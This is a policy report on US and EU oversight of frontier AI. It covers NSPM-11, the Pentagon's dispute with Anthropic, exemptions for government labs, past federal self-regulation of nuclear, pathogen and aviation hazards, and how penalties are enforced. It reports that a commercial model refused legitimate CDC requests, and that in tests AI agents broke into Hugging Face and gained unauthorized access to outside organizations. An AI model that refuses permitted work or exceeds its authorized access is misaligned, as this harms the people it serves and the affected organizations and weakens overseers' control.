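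NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance had banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of others. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a replacement policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, so the public text may not contain all the rules.

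Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source models, but they may "develop AI technologies internally" when security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Officials must also plan new high-security computing centers, and the Energy Department must use the Genesis Mission to develop national security applications. These provisions would give an agency the authority, and eventually the computers, to train a frontier model, though they don't order any agency to do so.

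The memorandum requires agencies to test their AI systems for security and reliability, and to make them controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor and correct them. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to propose standard testing methods. These duties overlap with the state laws on loss of control. But the memorandum does not explicitly require an agency to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it does not provide for a tester from outside the government. It defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term in any of its public instructions, so it creates no public duty to report an accident. Agency heads are accountable for some of the rules, but nobody can enforce the memorandum in court.

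Commentators disagree about the direction of the policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights. Klare sees the two June directives as a more cautious turn after a period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions. Both readings fit parts of the memorandum, which is cautious about foreign theft and dependence on suppliers but treats delay in adopting AI as a danger in itself.

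That concern about suppliers led to the memorandum's strictest rule. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects these policies to become contract terms.

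The rule can reduce safety by delaying fixes to military models. A company that found a dangerous flaw in a model could correct it at once for commercial customers, but would need approval to change the copy that the armed forces use. The government would need enough expertise of its own to judge the company's warning quickly.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The rule on suppliers followed a dispute over who may limit the military's use of a frontier model. Anthropic had agreed to terms that allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude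 was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that those who wrote existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions or designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

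Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. They reached opposite results:

- In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond before the penalties. By then the government no longer maintained that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
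- In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and authorized, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports. The majority also worried that constrained models might shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

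The two courts were partly considering different dangers. A company with no access to a deployed model cannot switch it off, but it could still train the next version to behave differently. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. The appeals court thought the possibility was enough. The Pentagon has the same difficulty as any outside evaluator, since nobody can yet rule out hidden behavior by inspecting a model's weights.

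The appeals court's decision may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

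The two restrictions were a weak safeguard, whoever wins the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. They were also the only limits in the dispute that came from outside the government and applied specifically to frontier AI. Without them, the Pentagon's use of the model is subject to general law, such as the Constitution and the laws of war, and to policies the executive branch can rewrite.

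### The arguments over exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that officials answerable to voters should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business, but argues that it should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A case from 2025 suggests that a company's safeguards can hinder an agency's work. A commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

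This is a good argument against letting a supplier control military operations, but it applies less to safety rules on training. Testing whether a model can escape its controls does not determine what a commander attacks. Congress is also accountable to voters and already sets rules for the armed forces.

Secrecy is a more direct objection to the rules as states have written them. A published framework could reveal which capabilities a laboratory was developing, and test results could show an enemy where a model fails. Some tests, such as those that measure whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, need classified information. But secrecy is mainly a reason to restrict who sees the results, which cleared inspectors could check without publishing anything.

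Supporters also point to the need for speed. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memo as an effort to speed up. A rule that delayed a defensive tool during an attack could lead to deaths. That risk supports an emergency exception, but few training runs would be too urgent for inspectors to work alongside them.

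The main argument against exempting government laboratories is that the danger does not depend on who owns the laboratory. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be equally harmful whether a thief copied it from Livermore or from a company. Government laboratories may protect their weights better, since they already guard nuclear secrets. But secrecy also means fewer people can notice a mistake, and those who do may have few people they can legally tell.

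An exemption for government laboratories could also lead companies to move work into them. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model for AI research, a company could gain two or three months by doing that research at an exempt federal site. There is no public evidence that any developer has moved frontier training into a government laboratory to avoid a rule, and today's rules are so light that developers have little reason to. The incentive would grow if legislators limited training itself. Contracts signed after such a law took effect would show whether developers were moving work to avoid it.

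### Wording that would cover public bodies

Congress could close most of the American gap with four clauses in a federal frontier law. They might read:

1. "Developer" means any person, and any department, agency or other body of the United States or of a state, that trains a frontier model or pays or directs another to train one. It includes the operator of a federally owned laboratory.
2. A public developer may withhold information from publication to protect national security. It may not withhold that information from cleared inspectors, who shall not report to any official responsible for the model.
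3. The President may suspend a duty for one named project for up to 90 days, by written notice to the armed services and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress.
4. A public body that uses another developer's frontier model shall report serious incidents to the inspectors. They shall give the developer the information it needs to correct the model.

The first clause would cover Livermore whether the law treated the government or the contractor as the developer. It would also cover anyone who pays for training, so an agency could not avoid the rules by hiring an exempt body. Intergovernmental immunity would not be an obstacle, because Congress would impose the duties and federal inspectors would check compliance. The last clause would deal with incidents that a company cannot see, without giving the company control over military use.

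A small inspectorate would cost little compared with the laboratories. Suppose four public sites could train frontier models and each needed five inspectors, twice the size of METR's team at Anthropic because of the extra security. At $400,000 each, the 20 inspectors would cost $8 million a year. Renting 1,000 chips for their tests, at $3 per chip per hour, would add about $26 million. The total of $34 million is a little over 1 percent of what Livermore alone spends, though secure buildings and networks would add to this.

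Delays and secrecy would be harder problems than funding. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months, so a new inspectorate might have to borrow cleared staff from the agencies it inspects, which would make it somewhat less independent. Each additional person with access would also increase the risk of a leak. If inspectors had to finish a 30-day review before a 67-day training run could begin, the project would take 45 percent longer. Reviewing the plans while engineers prepared the run would avoid most of that delay.

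The wording would still leave the president in charge of the laboratories and, in practice, most of their inspectors. The notice would inform Congress of an exemption, but Congress might not object. The wording would also have no effect on the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Academy of Military Science, which only Chinese law or an agreement with Beijing could cover.

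## How governments have overseen their own hazardous laboratories

The US government has inspected its own dangerous work for decades. It builds nuclear weapons, stores toxic waste, grows deadly pathogens and flies military aircraft, and it oversees each of these in a different way. Much of the evidence on how well this oversight has worked comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

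| Activity | Who sets the safety rules | Who inspects | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear work at Energy Department sites | The Energy Department | The department's own offices, plus a separate Safety Board at defense sites | The department; the Board can only recommend |
| Hazardous waste at federal sites | Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states | The EPA and the states | Courts, usually at a state's request |
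| Research on dangerous pathogens | The health and agriculture departments | Units of the same two departments | Those units, by suspending a laboratory's registration |
| Military aircraft | Each armed service | Each armed service | Each armed service |

### Self-regulation at nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates commercial reactors and almost all other users of nuclear material, including most federal ones. The Energy Department is the main exception, because Congress let it regulate its own nuclear safety. The program offices responsible for its weapons production and research also approve each facility's "safety basis", a technical analysis of whether the facility can operate safely. Contractors run nearly all the sites, and a separate headquarters office inspects the sites and can fine the contractors.

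GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found that this office did not know how many high-hazard facilities it oversaw. GAO counted 205, of which 31 lacked a safety basis that met requirements from 2001. The office had not inspected eight of the 22 sites in the previous five years. Inspectors usually waited until their next visit to check whether a site had fixed a fault, about three years later at the largest sites and six at smaller ones. At Los Alamos in 2008, they found many of the same problems they had reported in 2005.

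Fines did not solve this. Nine of the 25 most common violations were at least as frequent in 2007 as in 2005, although the total had fallen. Contractors reported about 220 violations a year, and the office responded with about 12 violation notices or warning letters a year, which could be reasonable if most violations were minor. The office could not fine the New Brunswick Laboratory, because the department ran it without a contractor.

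The department called GAO's report fundamentally flawed because GAO had judged the office by duties that the department had deliberately given to its program offices. This describes the disagreement fairly, but it supports GAO's main point, because the department had moved safety work to the offices with the strongest reason to keep production going.

### A Safety Board that can only recommend

Congress created an outside check in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has about 110 staff and five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that the Board cannot write regulations or impose penalties. It can investigate and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing. Its resident inspectors work at five of the ten defense sites, including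 the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The Board publishes their weekly reports, which shows that even very secret work can have outside inspectors who give the public some information about it.

By 2008 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had made 50 recommendations to the US Department of Energy. The department had accepted all of them, but some took up to 11 years to close, and ten of the 19 made since 1995 were still open. The department later rejected a recommendation on the safety of its tritium plant at Savannah River. The Board could respond only by asking for a yearly progress report, and the department missed the April 2026 deadline for one of these reports.

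The Board has since become much weaker. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that a departure in October 2025 left Patricia Lee as its only member, two short of the quorum of three. In the defense bill for 2020, Congress had stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended, which made vacancies more damaging. GAO warned that with one member the Board would be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings.

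The department also began to withhold information. DNFSB (2026), a letter to Congress in July 2026, reported eight explicit refusals in six months and described the Board's access problems as the most significant in its history. In January, the Board had reported delays but no formal refusals. By July, it had been unable to review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. The department had also approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules for two Pantex projects, then refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind them.

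The department said it refused access because some material was preliminary or internal and some concerned work outside the Board's remit. But the law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The Board cannot penalize a secretary who refuses, so its remedy is to tell Congress.

### The trials of outside regulation

The department came close to giving up self-regulation in the 1990s. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended that an outside agency regulate all of its nuclear safety, and the department promised to make the change over ten years, according to GAO's *Department of Energy*. It wanted a trial first, so starting in late 1997 the NRC simulated regulation at three sites, comparing each facility with the standards it would apply to a licensee.

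In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that its existing system could handle most of the problems that came up in regulating Department of Energy facilities. NRC officials argued that outside regulation would remove the conflict of interest in having the department police itself. The department abandoned the idea that year because it expected little extra safety for the money. It estimated that the change would cost $6 million to $13.5 million for a single spent-fuel basin at Savannah River, plus $1.5 million to $3.2 million a year afterwards.

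The NRC thought outside regulation would cost far less, because few facilities or procedures would need to change. GAO later found that much of the expected cost at the department's science laboratories would come from bringing them up to the department's own safety standards, which they did not yet meet.

The Safety Board sided with the department, warning in 1998 that outside regulation of defense sites could harm national security and would probably cost more than it was worth. The Board had an interest in opposing such regulation, since the NRC might have taken over much of its work. The security objection is also hard to reconcile with the NRC's existing role. By 2008 the NRC was regulating privately owned plants in Tennessee and Virginia that handled highly enriched uranium and worked almost entirely for the Energy and Defense departments.

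### State fines for federal waste

Ohio sued the Energy Department in 1986 over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald. The department accepted that it needed permits and that a court could fine it for disobeying an order to comply, but denied that it could be fined for past violations. If the department was right, a federal agency could break the law until a court ordered it to stop, and pay no fine if it then obeyed.

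The Supreme Court agreed with the department in April 1992. The opinion, in Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), applies the rule that Congress must waive the government's immunity from lawsuits unequivocally. The two pollution laws in the case allowed fines on any "person", but their general definitions of the word included states and cities and not the United States. The Court therefore found no clear permission to punish a federal agency.

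Congress reversed part of this result less than six months later with the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*, which made federal sites liable for fines under hazardous waste law, whether the fines were "punitive or coercive in nature". The law also strengthened the EPA, which the Congressional Research Service (1990) had described as "largely confined to jawboning" at federal sites. The EPA can now penalize another agency through an administrative order. It still does not take other agencies to court because, as EHS Daily Advisor explains, the executive branch may not sue itself, a limit that does not apply to states.

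Officials found no serious violations at 44 percent of the federal waste sites they inspected in 1993, according to FedCenter's *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage of the Federal Facility Compliance*, a page on a government website about environmental compliance. That share rose to 88 percent by 1998 and was still about 90 percent two decades later.

The new law probably caused some of the improvement, but these figures cannot show how much. The EPA began measuring only after the law passed, inspectors did not visit the same sites every year, and the end of the Cold War had closed some of the dirtiest plants. Comparing government sites with private ones over the same years would help separate the law's effect from a general improvement.

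Congress also left gaps in this waiver of immunity. The Energy Department could keep its immunity for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous if it followed an approved plan (U.S. Code's *Application of Federal, State, and local law to Federal facilities*). The waiver also does not cover other pollution laws. *Waiver of Federal Sovereign Immunity and the Clean Air Act* (Boes, 2011) describes how appeals courts disagreed about whether states could punish federal agencies for polluting the air.

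An AI law would face the same problem. If Congress defined "developer" to include federal agencies, the agencies would have to follow the rules, but a court might still block fines against them for past violations. Congress would also need to state that civil penalties apply to the United States, including penalties for violations that have ended.

### Pathogens and the Dugway shipments

The Federal Select Agent Program applies the same rules to government, university and company laboratories that hold "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. To hold one, a laboratory must register, submit its staff to FBI checks and accept inspections, some of them unannounced. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) counted 276 registered laboratories. The program can suspend or revoke a registration, which stops the laboratory's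 work with select agents.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run the program, and both own laboratories that it regulates. The two agencies agreed in 2015 that the CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories, but agriculture inspectors later led at least three of those inspections. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the agreement.

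From 2003 to 2016 the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. That may reflect the number of federal laboratories and how well they behaved rather than favoritism. GAO found more direct evidence of it. The program referred several laboratories to the health department's inspector general for failing to kill pathogens properly, but did not refer the department's own laboratories after two such incidents in 2014.

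No federal laboratory had paid a fine under the program, though the law allows up to $500,000 per violation and explicitly includes federal bodies. The inspector general had decided against such fines, partly because the money would only move from one part of the government to another. That objection is weaker if the fine comes out of a laboratory's own budget, since its managers would still lose the money.

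The program's worst known failure involved an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The laboratory irradiated anthrax spores to kill them so that other laboratories could use them safely, for example to test detection equipment. Some spores survived. Between 2004 and 2015, Dugway made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors, according to GAO. U.S. Army investigators reported that the shipments went to all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

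A commercial laboratory in Maryland discovered the problem in May 2015 by testing a sample. Nobody fell ill, but 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016). The Pentagon halted shipments, and an Army inquiry recommended considering discipline for a dozen people, as Federal News Network reported.

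Defense Department staff had apparently followed their written procedures, but a Pentagon review found the procedures inadequate, both for the radiation dose and for checking that the spores were dead, according to Inside Defense. The program's inspectors did not check whether such procedures worked, because they regarded that as the laboratory's job. They spent much of their time on inventories and records, and some laboratory representatives complained of having to match nicknames such as "Rob" to registered names such as "Robert".

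Random inspections might have exposed the problem at Dugway years earlier. More than half of the batches in its inventory contained live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015). If inspectors had tested five batches at random, they would have had about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5^5) of finding at least one live batch, provided they used a better test than Dugway's own, which repeatedly missed live spores.

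### Military aircraft

Federal law requires a civil aircraft to have an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but exempts the armed forces. Each service certifies its own aircraft, decides when to ground them and investigates most of its own accidents. A few military aircraft based on airliners, such as the KC-46 tanker, also have FAA certificates.

In 2020 the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which Congress had set up, reported that accidents outside combat had killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft over six years. The figures do not show that self-certification caused the deaths, since military crews practice dangerous flying that airlines avoid. The history of the V-22 Osprey is better evidence about self-certification. The services had known since 2010 that the aircraft's clutch could slip and then grip again violently. This caused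 a crash that killed five Marines in 2022, but the services did not begin replacing the suspect part across the fleet until 2023. After a different fault contributed to a crash that killed eight people later that year, they grounded every Osprey for three months. The services are willing to ground aircraft, but they can take years to fix a known fault.

The civilian system has failed too. A separate regulator is little use if it leaves the checking to the company, as the FAA did when it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

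After a Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14, Britain created a Military Aviation Authority inside the Ministry of Defence but separate from the commanders who operate military aircraft. Classified AI work could have a similar regulator, although the defense minister would still be in charge of both the regulator and the work it regulates.

### Why some arrangements worked better

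None of the four arrangements has all five features that GAO uses to judge the oversight of dangerous work: independence from the operator, access and the knowledge to use it, technical expertise, openness to the people affected, and the power to enforce rules.

Independence seems to matter most for enforcement. State officials who fine a federal waste site do not answer to the president, and waste is the only case with a large measured improvement. Four cases with such different hazards are too few to prove a connection, but the pathogen program's reluctance to refer its own department's laboratories is consistent with one. Britain avoids that conflict of interest because its Health and Safety Executive, which inspects pathogen laboratories, is independent of them.

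Inspectors with security clearances can work inside secret sites, as the Safety Board's have for decades. Their recent loss of access is an enforcement problem, because the Energy Department can refuse the Safety Board and keep operating. Under the pathogen program, a laboratory needs a valid registration to keep working, so the program can make cooperation a condition of operating. An AI law could likewise require government laboratories to hold a registration to train frontier models, which would lapse if they turned inspectors away.

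Giving the Safety Board the power to halt work would also give the department a reason to fix faults quickly. When the Board makes a recommendation, the department loses nothing by taking 11 years over it. An inspector might misuse the power to halt work or be wrong, and a mistaken halt could damage national defense. Congress could let the president overrule a halt within days, as long as the president gave written reasons to the committees that oversee the laboratory.

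A board needs a rule for vacancies, because a president can disable it by leaving its seats empty. Members could stay until their successors take office, or a career official could use the board's powers while it lacks a quorum.

### What would carry over to AI

The president's June memorandum on national security systems provides for no outside tester, so a government AI laboratory under it would be in much the same position as the nuclear sites before 1988. Cleared inspectors and registration could transfer to AI fairly directly, but three differences between AI and older hazards would require changes.

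#### Copies

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, whereas stealing a drum of waste means moving it. Pathogen inspectors already face a similar problem. Experts told GAO that someone could take a little material from a vial and grow more without it showing up in an inventory count. Counting copies of a model would be just as unreliable, so inspectors should focus on who can access the weights and whether the system blocks or records every transfer.

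#### Traces

A polluting plant contaminates soil and water, which a state can test years later even if the plant kept no records. A dangerous AI experiment may leave only computer logs, which the laboratory controls. Inspectors would need their own copy of the logs as the computers produced them, in a form the laboratory could not alter. Monitoring the chips at a known site would reveal a large training run, but probably not later experiments on the finished model.

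#### Speed

El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer, could train a model at the American legal threshold in about 67 days. If inspectors came only every three years, as they did at the larger nuclear sites, the laboratory could finish 16 such runs between visits. Inspectors would also have to report faster. In 2016 the CDC took up to 224 working days to issue a report on a pathogen inspection, long enough for four runs on El Capitan. Resident inspectors would remove the wait between visits, but they would need authority to act before a report was finished.

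Stopping work should be easier in AI than in a nuclear plant, at least during training. Engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can pause and resume without losing much work. A two-week halt would lengthen a 67-day run by about a fifth. Halting a model the armed forces were already using would be riskier, and the halt might not reach every copy. The power to stop work would therefore be most useful before a model leaves the laboratory.

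Inspectors would also have to run their own tests on models, because a laboratory could follow its safety framework exactly and still misjudge what its model can do. Written procedures were not enough at Dugway, even though irradiation was a much more mature technique than AI safety testing is now.

### Governments without independent courts or auditors

All four cases come from the United States, where a state could sue the national government and Congress could rewrite the law when the state lost. They cannot show whether similar rules would work in China, where courts answer to the Communist Party and no independent legislature audits the government. A Chinese ministry could still inspect a state AI institute strictly if the leadership feared an accident. But if the leadership ordered the institute's managers to ignore the inspectors, the managers might have nobody to appeal to, and the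 inspectors might have no independent body to report this to.

The evidence would also be harder to get. Most of the failures described above are public because GAO could question officials and publish its findings, or because the Safety Board had to tell Congress about refusals. A government without such bodies could have the same failures and publish no figures, so a clean official record would be weak evidence that its laboratories were safe. Other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence or on treaty inspections.

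In the United States, the Safety Board still has a legal right of access and Congress still receives its letters, but the Board had not regained the missing information by July 2026. Courts and auditors give outsiders a way to expose a government that stops cooperating with its own inspectors, but somebody with power still has to act on the findings.

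## What happens when a company or a state breaks the rules

The US Energy Department could turn its Safety Board away because refusing had no consequences for the department. Frontier AI rules have the same weakness if nothing happens to those who break them. A company will weigh a possible fine against what it gains by breaking a rule. A foreign government may not be subject to any court, so other governments have to use trade, access to chips or threats to get it to comply.

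### How large a fine has to be

The expected penalty for a violation is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If regulators catch 10 percent of violations and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. A company that cared only about money would break the rule whenever doing so gained it more than $100,000.

The heavier American duties cover companies with yearly revenue of roughly $500 million or more, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that amount. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would cost that company $300 million, and if the violation had a 10 percent chance of being detected, the expected penalty would be $30 million.

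Suppose the larger company would lose $20 million in profit by delaying a release for a week to finish the tests its safety framework requires. If regulators caught 10 percent of violations, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable. A 3 percent fine is large enough. A single $1 million fine would be too small even if regulators caught every violation.

Better detection reduces the fine that regulators need. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a $40 million fine would be enough. For ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

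The formula leaves out the chance that officials find a violation but decide not to sue, or sue and lose, which lowers the expected penalty. It also leaves out bad publicity and private lawsuits, which raise it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and damages in such a case could exceed any fine under state law.

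### What each law allows

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who may seek it | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | None in the penalty section |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | None in the penalty section |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | None comparable to the EU's |
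| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but not that it stop training |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) penalizes only large developers, for four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this section sets no fine if they don't. New York's penalty provision, *Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), also applies only to large developers.

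Total penalties could exceed the table's figures because the maximum applies to each violation. If a court counted 20 missing test reports as 20 violations, California could seek $20 million. The section has no rule for counting a failure that continues for months.

New York's maximum penalties used to be ten times as large. According to Morrison Foerster, they were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones until lawmakers amended the act. The earlier text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), also let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The amended section provides only for monetary penalties. The Attorney General might still seek an order under New York's general law against repeated illegal conduct in business, and California has a similar law, but nobody appears to have used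 either law this way against a frontier developer.

Private citizens cannot sue over violations of New York's act. In Illinois, too, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that they can win only an injunction and their legal fees. An engineer fired in retaliation would have to seek compensation under other laws.

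Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in Congress on September 24 that would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would exceed California's maximum after four days and reach about $91 million after a year. This would give a company a reason to fix a long-running fault, but a violation that ended within a day would cost at most $250,000.

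### The first complaint under California's law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

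As of early December, California's Attorney General does not appear to have filed any publicly known lawsuit under the act. Eleven months without one could mean that companies are complying, that investigations are still under way or that nobody is finding the violations.

The complaint also shows one difficulty with enforcing a company's own promises. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant before it could decide whether OpenAI had followed it. A company that loses such an argument can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

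### Europe's first four months of enforcement

The European Commission had little leverage over frontier developers until its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, so when it wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, it could only ask. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised to secure access to Mythos, if needed, once enforcement began. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can now fine a company that refuses access for an official evaluation or sends incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

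The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three new reporting channels: one for public complaints, a secure one for people who work with AI providers, and one for companies that build their own systems on another provider's model. The announcement predates the first information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed those requests to reporters in late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A spokesman later said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, according to MLex.

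Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mills gives September 1 for the group of more than 30. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

#### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

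The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during tests in the summer, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Foo reported for Reuters on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies before its powers began. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent formal requests because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

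The European Commission could open formal AI Act proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though the decision may slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not announced a fine against any developer under these rules.

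The companies have a plausible defense because the AI Act excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers disagree, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

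The Commission can reply that the Act's preamble expects providers to evaluate dangerous models before first placing them on the market, which makes little sense if everything before release is exempt. The exclusion would also be weaker for a model the company was already selling when the test took place. If the companies win this argument, Europe's fines will not apply to many accidents inside laboratories.

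#### Recalling a model

Regnier told reporters on September 11 that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under the legal text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may only request those steps, and a provider that ignores the request becomes liable for a fine. A company with $10 billion in turnover could therefore keep a model on the market by risking a $300 million fine, though the Commission could also impose periodic payments.

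A recall works best on a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch off European access within minutes. It has little effect on an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The Commission can also settle a case by making a company's promises binding. That might fix a dangerous practice sooner than a fine would, because before imposing a fine the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under a similar law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. At that pace, a case that began this month would end in late 2028, and the company might have replaced the model several times by then.

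### How federal action could weaken the state laws

The three state laws are similar enough to work as a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), because developers offer their models across the country. If a court struck down one law, a developer would still have to meet most of the same duties under the other two. An act of Congress could override all three at once, which is called pre-emption. The federal government can also argue in court that existing federal law already pre-empts them.

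In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation and dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS notes that the order also outlines limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and financial pressure. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

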